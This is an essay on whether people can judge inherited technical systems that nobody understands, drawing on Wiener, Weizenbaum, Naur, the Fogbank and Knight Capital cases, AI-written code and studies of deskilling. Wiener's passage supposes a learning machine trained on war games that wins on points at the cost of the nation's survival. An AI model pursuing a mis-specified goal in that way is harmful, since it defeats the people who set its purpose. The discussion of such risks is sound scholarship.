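# Judging the purpose of technical systems that no one understands any longer

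## What does it mean to understand a system and to judge its purpose?

A technical system is a machine or program together with the people who build, run and maintain it and the rules they follow. Examples are railway signalling and the software that pays a country's pensions, along with the clerks who know its quirks. Such systems often outlast the careers of the people who made them. New staff learn to operate them and teach their successors to do the same, and eventually nobody there can say why a certain part works the way it does. Writers on computing have argued since about 1960 over what people in that position can still know about a system, and whether they can still judge if it does them any good.

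The argument is hard to follow because two of its main words keep changing meaning. To understand a system means to be able to explain why it behaves as it does, predict what it will do in new conditions, and change it safely. People often have one of these abilities without the others. A night porter may be able to predict that the boiler will cut out whenever someone runs two baths, without knowing why.

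"Purpose" is worse, because it covers four different things:

- what the makers of the system intended;
- what its present users want from it;
- the goal written into it, meaning the rule or target that the machine actually follows;
- what it in fact brings about.

In a new system with attentive owners, the four may be so similar that one word is enough for all of them, but they tend to diverge over the years.

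People who inherit a system have to make a factual judgement about what it does and a second judgement about whether its effects are acceptable. Effects are acceptable if people, on reflection, are willing to have them. Reflection matters because people also put up with effects they have never noticed or never thought of as a choice. Nobody can judge effects without some knowledge of what they are. It is much less clear that anybody needs to know how the machine produces them, and much of the disagreement is about this.

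### A rule that nobody remembers

In an invented example, a public office pays housing benefit, and its program delays payment for six weeks whenever a claimant has changed address twice in twelve months. Programmers added the rule thirty years ago because a ring of fraudsters was moving the same few names between empty flats and collecting money at each. The police broke up the ring, and the trick would no longer work because the local offices now share one register. The programmers have since retired, and the office has thrown away the memo that explained the rule.

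The makers intended to stop that ring. The present staff want the program to pay the right people on the right day. If a claimant asks about the delay, they call it "a verification step", though nobody verifies anything during the six weeks. The goal written into the program is a count of address changes, a threshold of two and a wait of forty-two days; the word "fraud" does not appear in it. The rule's effect is to delay payments to people who move often, including seasonal workers, tenants on short lets, and people who leave a violent home for a shelter and then move to a flat. Some of them fall behind with the rent and have to move a third time.

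Someone who asked what the rule is for would get a different answer from each source. She would find the threshold in the code, hear the story about verification from the staff, and see the delays in the payment records. Only a retired programmer could tell her about the ring.

The office understands its program only in part. Nobody there can explain the rule. The staff predict well what the program will do in ordinary cases, since they have seen hundreds of them. They would predict badly if a town renamed a district and renumbered its streets in the same year, because the program would record two changes of address for every household and stop paying the whole town. No one can change the program safely either. Suppose a young programmer deletes the rule, not knowing that a second program, written years ago, uses the list of held claims to work out how much cash the office needs each month.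 Without the list, the second program fails. She puts the rule back and adds an exception for shelters, so her successor has to explain both the rule and the exception.

Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the forgotten history, though the question looks easy once someone has laid all this out. If the ring were still at work, a six-week wait might be justified, and a manager who doesn't know why the rule exists can't exclude the possibility that it prevents something she has never seen. People can still see the harm after the makers' intention is forgotten, but they can't tell what benefit was supposed to justify it.

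### The argument for pessimism

Between 1960 and 1980, three people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed an argument that people who inherit such systems lose the ability to judge them. None of the three stated it in quite this form, but in order, it goes as follows.

1. To judge a system's effects in any useful way, people must know what it does while they can still do something about it.
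2. Understanding of a machine may arrive long after the machine has done its work.
3. Large systems take many programmers many years to build, and most of those programmers have left by the time the system is in use. Nobody then understands the whole.
4. People who do not understand a system cannot change it safely, and people who depend on it cannot drop it. So they keep it, add to it and hand it on.
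5. A system with no author and no stated theory behind it gives its critics no reasons to examine and nobody's values to dispute.
6. The heirs can therefore neither correct the system nor properly criticise it, and they trust it without grounds.

Some of this is observation about how programming teams work. The claim about authors concerns what criticism requires. Much of the argument depends on that claim, and it has the least support.

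### Criticism that comes too late

The worry about timing comes from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wanted to refute the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

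Wiener's evidence was checkers programs. The simplest kind judges a position by a list of features, such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and gives each a fixed weight. A learning program stops from time to time to find the weights that best distinguish its past wins from its losses, then plays on with those weights. After ten to twenty hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them. The programmers still knew the list and the procedure, but they no longer had what Wiener called an effective understanding of many of the steps behind the machine's moves.

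Norbert Wiener granted that people may be able, in principle, to work out how any machine behaves, but this might take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, in which case criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A power switch does not solve this if the operator doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he can't sense the position of his limbs. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a learning machine trained on war games might win a victory on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be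 sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The bottle factory is a weaker example of a system no one understands than it seems. Its owner could understand it completely, since it just makes bottles as fast as it can. But the goal written into the machine no longer matches what he wants, and to notice this he needs a report from the warehouse more than a closer knowledge of the machinery. The workings of the checkers program really are obscure, but anyone can see whether it won. Wiener combined obscure workings with a mismatched goal only in his forecast of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from a game.

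His machines were also fast, and their makers were still around, whereas inherited systems are mostly slow. Near the end of the article, he did say that the same difficulty arises whichever partner is slower. His example was the individual scientist working within the development of science, a process in which fifty years count as a day. The scientist must keep re-checking the belief that the whole enterprise serves human ends, and one person can do only part of that checking. The benefits rule is also slow. It does the same thing every week for thirty years, and no one stays in the right position long enough to see both the reason for it and the result.

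### Systems without authors

Twelve years later Joseph Weizenbaum, another MIT professor, quoted those passages in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) and declared that the situation they described had arrived. He was writing about large conventional programs, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam and those that ran war games in the Pentagon. Teams built these systems over many years, he wrote, and most of the original programmers had left or turned to other things before the systems came into use. So people began to rely on a system just when no person or small team could understand its inner workings any longer.

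In his account, decisions therefore rested on rules that no one knew explicitly. The rules also became immune to change, because without detailed understanding any substantial modification was likely to stop the system working. His everyday example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but nobody could change much or do without, because too many people had come to depend on them.

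Weizenbaum most feared the passing of computer systems from one generation to the next. People also pass on knowledge, but because they die, each generation has to learn it afresh, losing some and adding some. He called this filtering and accrual. A computer system that people can extend but not otherwise alter, and cannot abandon, passes to the next generation unfiltered. He thought this might lead to a world where the facts that count were settled long ago.

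Weizenbaum named two large programs that he thought sound. Dendral contained more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates know, and Mathlab did the same for applied mathematics. Both rested on explicit theories. If a user thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer, and the cause isn't a programming error, the user disagrees with a particular piece of mathematics and can argue about that. The programs that governments and armies relied on were mostly patchworks of techniques that programmers had combined until the program worked. Weizenbaum added that programmers were quick to build the lessons of the theory-based programs into the patchworks, which then "worked" better. A patchwork can therefore improve for years while the reasons for its behaviour get no clearer.

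If the programmers had written down the theory behind the benefits rule, they might have said that people who claim under false addresses change address far more often than honest claimants do. Someone could check that claim against this year's cases and find that it was no longer true. The rule itself, "two moves, forty-two days", can't be checked in this way because it is neither true nor false.

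Weizenbaum's father used to end arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author, work out the author's values, and agree or disagree. He argued that nobody could do this with the Pentagon's systems because they had, in a very real sense, no authors. Responsibility had "altogether evaporated", and with it any basis for challenging the systems' output.

He took the argument further in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he quoted Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, on programs that grow by patches which their programmers only partly understand. Several programmers each test the program on their own examples and insert their own advice. The program becomes more effective, but none of them understands all of it. Minsky objected to the saying that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do, because there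 isn't any one programmer. The book's chapter *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* also describes a programmer who sets out to build a very large system with grandiose and extremely imprecise goals. The makers of such a system never had a definite intention for later generations to lose.

The 1972 article provides little evidence. It gives no details of the military systems, and its one dated failure, the loss of 117 weather balloons on 11 September 1971, came from a programming error. Such an error can also happen in a small new program whose author is still available to explain it. Weizenbaum also allowed for few cases between a system that people dare not touch and one that they wreck. Much maintenance work falls between the two, as when the programmer adds an exception for shelters.

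One can also reply that he had described bad programs in the hands of poor managers, and that most of the danger goes away if a program displays its line of reasoning from question to answer and managers remain willing to overrule it. This helps with a program like Mathlab, where the line of reasoning is the theory, but it helps less with the benefits office. The program there could print "held: two changes of address in twelve months" on every letter, which would be a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, and the office would still not know what the rule was for.

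### It depends who is asking

Both men wrote as though a system were either understood or not. Rosenberg (1980), a master's student of Weizenbaum's at MIT, asked what that could mean in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*. He counted the people who design, maintain and use the programs as part of the system, and argued that incomprehensibility depends on the context and on the standard the inquirer applies, rather than being a fixed property of the system. An airline's reservation system may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. People may know a system well enough to rely on it in normal use but not well enough to risk changing it.

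The claim that no one understands a system any longer is therefore seldom true without qualification. In the benefits office, an auditor who asks only who gets paid late, and by how long, can get a full answer from the payment records, but the programmer who wants to delete the rule has a harder question and gets no answer. The pessimist's argument works only if the heirs lack the particular understanding that their judgement requires.

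Rosenberg also made the contrast between theories and patchworks more exact. The thesis uses the example of MACSYMA, a very large program for solving problems in the integral calculus. Most of its users knew nothing about its code, but they understood its aims and how it worked towards them because they knew the mathematics, which they could also use to catch a wrong answer. A theory like this can reveal that something has gone wrong without showing which line of code to repair. Where no such theory exists, the system itself serves as the theory of its own use, and anyone who doubts it can only dispute an enormous mass of code.

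The thesis gives purpose more attention than either of the earlier articles does. Rosenberg held that people trust a system according to its perceived purpose, which may differ from its real one, and that trust is appropriate only as far as people know the real purposes and how well the system serves them. The two can diverge when designers aim at a symptom. A school system that buys computers to make up for a shortage of teachers may know exactly how the machines deal with the shortage and never see why the pupils still don't learn. They can also diverge when people narrow the end to fit the means, which the political theorist Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation. The benefits staff have begun to do this with their "verification step".

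By 1980 researchers were working on ways to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it is required to do. Rosenberg thought these methods useful but pointed out that no proof can establish that the specification matches what its writers had in mind. The housing program would easily pass such a test because it holds payments for exactly forty-two days.

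Rosenberg's thesis contains analysis but no measurements, and Rosenberg is candid about its sources. It opens with a report that a vice-president of the computer maker Burroughs thought incomprehensible systems were the industry's most serious problem, and the footnote reads "Hearsay". Its rule about trust also looks too strict at first, since people trust many things on their record alone. Rosenberg's partial answer is that a record covers only conditions that have already occurred. If nobody has a theory of the system, running it under new conditions is little better than experimenting on the people who depend on it. How much that matters depends on the stakes, and an airline's booking system need not meet the same standard as a military command system. Rosenberg suggests that people should probably not modify a system that was never designed to be changed reliably, such as the US Social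 Security Administration's computer system, but concedes that changes may prove necessary in practice.

### Customs and markets have no authors either

The claim that a thing must have an author before anyone can judge it now looks doubtful. The custom of dowry has no author, yet people have attacked and defended it for centuries. Tenants also judge the general level of rents in a city to be too high, although nobody sets it.

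Rosenberg describes a case that counts against the teacher's argument. In the late 1960s the designers of a computer system for the Bank of America discovered that no organised set of rules governed the whole business of banking. Staff handled routine transactions in a standard way and many others informally, case by case, allowing for a client's circumstances. No one had designed this practice, but it worked, and when it produced a contradiction somebody noticed and settled it, sometimes by being lenient. The computer needed explicit rules, so the designers wrote some, which unintentionally left staff less room for personal decisions. The informal practice was easier to correct than the designed system, apparently because staff could see a case go wrong and act differently the next time.

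Someone on Weizenbaum's side could answer that this is just the difference between a custom and a program. A custom lasts only as long as people practise it, so each generation can let it lapse, whereas the housing program will hold payments for six weeks whether or not anyone still agrees with the rule. There is also a difference Weizenbaum did not mention. A family that has to find a dowry knows which custom requires it, but the claimant who has moved twice knows only that the money is late, and for all she knows the cause is the post, a slow clerk, or a mistake she made on the form.

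## How is understanding lost when a system's makers leave?

Weizenbaum observed that most of the programmers of a large system have left by the time people rely on it, but he did not say what they take with them. The program they leave behind is a complete and exact text that anyone who knows the language can read, yet a change of staff sets an organisation back by far more than the few weeks it would take to read it. The best-known explanation is Naur's (1985). In *Programming as Theory Building*, he held that programmers mainly produce knowledge, which stays in their own heads, and that the program text and its documentation are by-products.

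### A compiler changes hands

His main case concerned a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can carry out. Group A had written a compiler for a language L, and it worked very well. Group B needed one for a slightly larger language, L + M, on a different computer, and decided to start from A's. B's contract gave it the full program text with notes, much written discussion of the design, and A's personal advice.

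While designing the extensions, B sent its proposals to A for review. In several major cases, A's members saw at once that B had ignored facilities the compiler already had for accommodating the new features, even though the documentation discussed them at length. B had instead planned patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. A suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. B was highly motivated and had all the documents, yet it could not see that the existing structure already handled problems of this kind.

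B finished its compiler with this help. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from A. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it useless.

Naur described what A had and B lacked using an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, someone has a theory if she can do a thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory, a student must know that force equals mass times acceleration, see that this applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise the next case when she meets it. Naur thought nobody could write this ability down as rules, because it depends on seeing similarities between cases, and nobody can state criteria for these, just as nobody can for the likeness between two faces.

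A programmer who has the theory of a program can therefore do three things that a newcomer can't do from the documents. She can say which activity in the world each part deals with and what the program leaves out. She can explain why each part is as it is. When somebody wants the program to do something new, she can see which existing part the new demand resembles. The theory of the housing-benefit program would include the empty flats and the obvious fact that a family whose street gets a new number hasn't moved.

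Naur's second case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which its producer adapted for each customer. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full-time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The customers' own programmers had documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly misunderstood the documents and ran into difficulties that the fault-finders easily resolved.

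Understanding is lost gradually after the makers leave. A successor has to change the program and can usually find several ways that produce the right behavior. Some fit the original design and others conflict with it, but only someone with the theory can tell which, so the successor picks one that works. The next programmer has to make sense of both the design and the patch, but by then the person who knew the reason for the patch has also left. None of these programmers need be careless, and the one who added the exception for shelters was not.

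In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. Computers may go on running a dead program, with useful results, and the death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Programmers can keep a program alive by working closely with newcomers, who learn much as a music student learns from a teacher. Naur called reviving a dead program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible". He added that a new team will nearly always know something of the old theory and may manage a revival, but at great cost, and its theory may not match the program text. He advised organisations to discard the old text and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more and possibly less.

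This evidence comes from two cases that Naur knew from his own work or from people who had taken part. Nobody ran a comparison in which a third group got the documents but no advice, so it is hard to say how much worse group B would have done without advice. Tight deadlines or weak programmers could also have caused the ten years of decay. Researchers at the time were not collecting the evidence that would settle the question. Naur mentioned a detailed study of changes to a large commercial system with 500 programmers, but it did not record how long any of them had worked on the system.

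### Learning to make Fogbank again

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi studied this kind of knowledge among bomb designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), using designers' recollections and the historical record of how nuclear weapons spread. Explicit knowledge, by their definition as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is whatever people can put into words or symbols and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what they haven't put into words, and perhaps can't, so it passes mainly from person to person. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing than to copying.

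Scientists at the weapons laboratories in New Mexico and California had the same worry that year. They feared that in ten or twenty years the country would be unable to maintain its stockpile, so they were writing down what they knew for an archive called the Knowledge Preservation Project (Los Angeles Times, 1995). A test of how much written records could help came sooner than that, and it concerned manufacturing more than design.

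Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. The government made it at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the production facility, apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that needed new Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency no longer knew how to make the material, because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the expert staff had retired or left.

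The agency knew that making Fogbank again was one of the main risks, so it planned to build a new facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered a substitute material but rejected it in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests and partly because the agency had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency's own review of an earlier refurbishment listed "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong. But the new facility opened about a year late, and work in the pilot plant stopped for a time when the money went to other warheads. In March 2007 the final batches had problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September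 2007 to September 2008.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant in Texas ready during the delay. The auditors mainly blamed management, and noted that the delay in opening the facility was almost exactly as long as the delay in the programme. Their judgement seems fair, because although the lost knowledge made the material a risk to the programme, the agency used up the time it had set aside for that risk.

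TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* that describes the technical cause. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new process produced a purer material than the old one, and the material needed a certain impurity to work as intended. The old purification had always left some of that impurity behind, and a later production step depended on it, but nobody had documented, tested or controlled it. Once the engineers understood this, they worked out the right amount, added it on purpose and monitored it.

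In its answers to frequently asked questions, which appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe but admitted that the departure of experienced staff complicated the work. The agency may well have had the recipe, but the recipe left out the impurity because the people who wrote it didn't know that the impurity mattered.

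This makes Fogbank a different sort of loss from the one MacKenzie and Spinardi described. No retired chemist knew the missing fact, so interviews with the retired staff might not have uncovered it. A veteran at the next bench might still have prevented the failure by insisting on the old cleaning method, without being able to say why. The case is also relevant to Naur's claim that nobody can revive a program from its documents. The first attempt, from records, failed as he would have predicted. But the engineers then experimented and found a better explanation than the original makers had. They could do this because they knew what the finished material had to be like and could test each batch against it. The clerks in the benefits office have no such test, since they don't know what result the six-week delay was meant to achieve.

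### Old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, still had its old program in working order, or nearly so, and had no trouble with missing records. An October 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, describes the events.

Knight's software for sending orders to the stock exchanges contained a function called Power Peg. It broke a customer's order into small ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the whole order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

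In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag in orders that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag set started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending out small orders. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the firm made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million.

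Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. As the losses mounted, staff tried to stop them by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had the old code underneath, so they began to run Power Peg too. Most engineers would first try going back to the previous version, which is a good remedy if someone knows that version is safe.

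The regulator faulted Knight mainly for poor controls. A second technician to check the installation, or a firm limit on the total value of orders, would probably have prevented most of the loss, and neither would have required anyone to remember Power Peg. This is a real objection to treating the case as one of lost understanding, but each decision looked reasonable to a person who didn't know that the function could still run and had lost its counter. The firm could have lost this knowledge without anyone resigning, because for nine years no one had a reason to think about the code.

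### Ageing software in government

Governments depend on software much older than Knight's. In July 2025 congressional auditors reported that the US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, typically about 80 per cent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. Of the 11 critical systems they judged most in need of modernisation, eight used outdated programming languages. The ten systems on a similar list in 2019 were between about 8 and 51 years old. In Britain, the National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that government departments had at least 228 legacy systems, and that the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to cyber attack.

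These figures measure age and money, not how many systems no one understands. A program from 1975 may still be alive in Naur's sense because a team has looked after it ever since, with each member training the next, while a program from 2019 may have lost its whole team in one round of redundancies. More revealingly, the auditors reported in 2016 that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain its programs in COBOL, a business language from about 1960. The agency had the program text and could have trained people in the language, so it evidently thought the retired staff knew something more.

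### Code that nobody ever understood

In most of these cases, someone once understood the system and others failed to take over that understanding. With code written by AI, there may never have been such a person. A programmer can describe what she wants, have a model write it, and accept the code after seeing that it works, without anyone ever knowing why it is written the way it is.

The AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic said that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of its research and development work, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The paper points out that a person can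 approve such work without understanding it. It proposes regular oral examinations, called comprehension audits, to find out whether anyone understands the work.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of work done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A colleague who posts under the name roon said there was really no choice but to have a second copy of the model read what the first had produced, and that people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

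Three remarks don't establish what thousands of engineers do. Bodkin and colleagues also looked at leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The volume of code had risen while the number of human review comments per line had fallen, and code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say. But the trend is what one would expect if people had stopped reading the code.

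The programmer who asked a model for code usually still understands it in part, because she knows what she wanted it to do and which problem in the world it is meant to solve. That knowledge is part of what Naur meant by a theory. But she can't say why a given part is as it is, or tell whether the next change will fit. There may also be a better written record than the makers of older systems left, since a company can keep the request, the drafts and the model's own commentary. But group B also had plenty of documentation, and still needed group A to explain what it meant.

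Managers may also fail to notice the gap. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this masking. A company sees plausible output from AI, concludes that AI has replaced the skills needed to produce it, and hires fewer people. It discovers what it was missing when something breaks and it needs someone who knows how past decisions shaped the system. The paper synthesizes other people's findings and doesn't measure how often this happens. Rohde also worries that beginners who aren't hired will never acquire the skills.

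### AI as a reader of old code

There is more hope in using the same models to read old programs. Few people want to spend a year reading a million lines of COBOL, but a model can read them repeatedly. People also use AI to rebuild source code when only the compiled program survives.

Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, tested how well language models can document such code (Diggs et al., 2024, *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*). They had the models write line-by-line comments for a health-records system in an old language called MUMPS and for programs in IBM mainframe assembly language. The comments were generally complete, readable, useful and free of made-up details, though the models had more difficulty with assembly language. None of the automatic metrics the team tried reliably measured comment quality. Someone who can read MUMPS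 therefore still has to check the comments, and such people are becoming scarce.

Morgan Stanley told the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2025 that an in-house tool built on OpenAI's models had gone through nine million lines of old code that year and saved its developers 280,000 hours. The tool turns old code into a plain-English specification, from which developers write the modern version. The figure for hours saved is the bank's own estimate, and it doesn't measure whether the specifications are correct.

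A trial from the same year is less encouraging. METR, a group that evaluates AI, asked experienced open-source programmers to work on their own large projects with and without AI tools. Rohde reports that they took 19 per cent longer with the tools, though they believed they had been faster. They complained, among other things, that the models didn't use important tacit knowledge about the project. Those were the tools of early 2025, and a model that can lead a quarter of Anthropic's research work is clearly much better at finding its way around a large program. But the complaint was partly about knowledge that wasn't in the files at all, and a model can't recover that by reading the files better.

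The blogger codepoetics argues in *Holding A Theory* that a language model has no theory of the program, and so tends to extend it in odd ways, as group B did. But the program contains traces of its makers' theory, and the model is almost inhumanly good at following them. The argument has no data behind it, but it fits the evidence above fairly well. It also suggests that AI will help most with old systems whose makers left many traces in names, comments and a consistent design. The patched compiler in Naur's story would have fewer traces to follow, and the benefits program hardly any. A model asked about the six-week delay would probably guess, correctly, that it had something to do with fraud. But nobody in the office could confirm this, and they would be just as satisfied with a different guess that sounded equally sensible.

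AI also makes it cheap to follow Naur's advice to replace a dead program with a new one. He gave that advice because programmers who solve a problem afresh build a theory as they go. If a model does the rewriting, the office gets clean new code, but its staff may understand it no better than the old program.

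## Does relying on automation keep the next generation from learning?

Naur held that newcomers learn a program by working on it beside people who already know it. If a machine does that work instead, newcomers may never learn the program, and those who know it may fall out of practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described both problems in industrial plants, where a computer kept a process steady and an operator stood by in case something went wrong.

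Bainbridge observed that the designers of such plants tended to think of operators as unreliable and tried to do without them. The designers automated whatever they could and left operators with an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks. Operators mostly had to watch the computer and take over when it failed.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Even an experienced operator becomes a beginner again after several years of only watching. The computer usually hands over control because something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. She also has to work out quickly what state the plant is in. People who ran plants by hand used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to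 get a feel for it.

Even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Better displays would not remove the main problem, which is that the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, so she can't check each decision as it happens. At most she can judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall, and Bainbridge asked what the operator would base that on if her judgement wasn't good enough to run the process in the first place.

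Bainbridge also raised the worry that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, and were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". With automation, an expert may lose a skill and a beginner may never acquire it. These problems need different remedies, since an expert may recover the skill with some practice, but a beginner has to learn it for the first time. Bainbridge measured neither problem, but researchers have recently begun to measure both in people who use AI.

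### Colonoscopy with and without AI

A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI tools now analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that introduced such a tool. They compared the examinations doctors did without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those they did without it in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors did 1,443 such examinations, and their detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The margin of error on the fall runs from about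 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some or all of the fall. The review found no other study that directly measured whether clinicians lose skill.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share barely changed, from 28.3 per cent before to 26.7 per cent with the tool and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the tool, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards,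 which was about the same as at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were using AI in some examinations during the weeks when Budzyń's team measured them without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Perhaps doctors lose the habit of waiting for the AI's box once they stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

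The two studies also conflict less than their headlines suggest. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31 per cent, with a range of 11 to 47 per cent. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7 per cent, with a range from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. A true fall of about 20 per cent would fit both. The Norwegian measure is also cruder, because it leaves out small polyps and doctors judge size by eye. Individual results varied, with three of the experienced doctors improving and three getting worse.

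So the evidence that AI erodes the skill of experienced doctors is weak, and any erosion looks modest and may be reversible. But these doctors still did the whole examination by hand while a machine pointed things out on the screen, whereas Bainbridge's operator had stopped doing the job. A closer comparison to that operator is an organisation that hands a task over completely and then loses the machine. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants in roughly this position in 2018, after they lost software they had relied on. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites their work for the claim that switching a system off doesn't bring back the abilities it displaced, and that the organisation may lack skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in its own decisions. This is plausible, but Frimpong doesn't measure how much skill people lose or how long they take to regain it. Organisations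 that abandon a system rarely publish what happened to their staff afterwards.

### Programmers learning with an assistant

The evidence is better for beginners, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two small features with it. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write correct code for both tasks. The others had the documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without help.

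According to Anthropic, where the researchers work, the people with the assistant scored 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it scored 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults). The group with the assistant finished a little sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The likely reason is that the group without AI ran into three times as many errors, including errors specific to Trio that were later covered in the quiz, and had to fix each one themselves. Among the people with the assistant, scores depended heavily on how they used it. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, and those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But the few who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the answer scored highest, at 86 per cent, and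 took about as long as people who worked without help.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or able and would have done well anyway. The trial therefore doesn't show that beginners in general would learn more by asking for explanations. It also covered one library in a single short session, so nobody knows what the same people would have remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin told everyone beforehand that a quiz would follow, whereas people at work usually face no quiz and have deadlines that give them a reason to delegate. The assistant was a chat program of a kind that agents have since overtaken, so a beginner today can delegate far more than these programmers could.

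*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) brings together other trials, which give mixed results. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an assistant, then tested everyone without it under supervision. Those who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance improved people's work while they had it but then harmed their unaided work by about 0.42 standard deviations. Fan and colleagues found that students who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but learned no more or less than the others.

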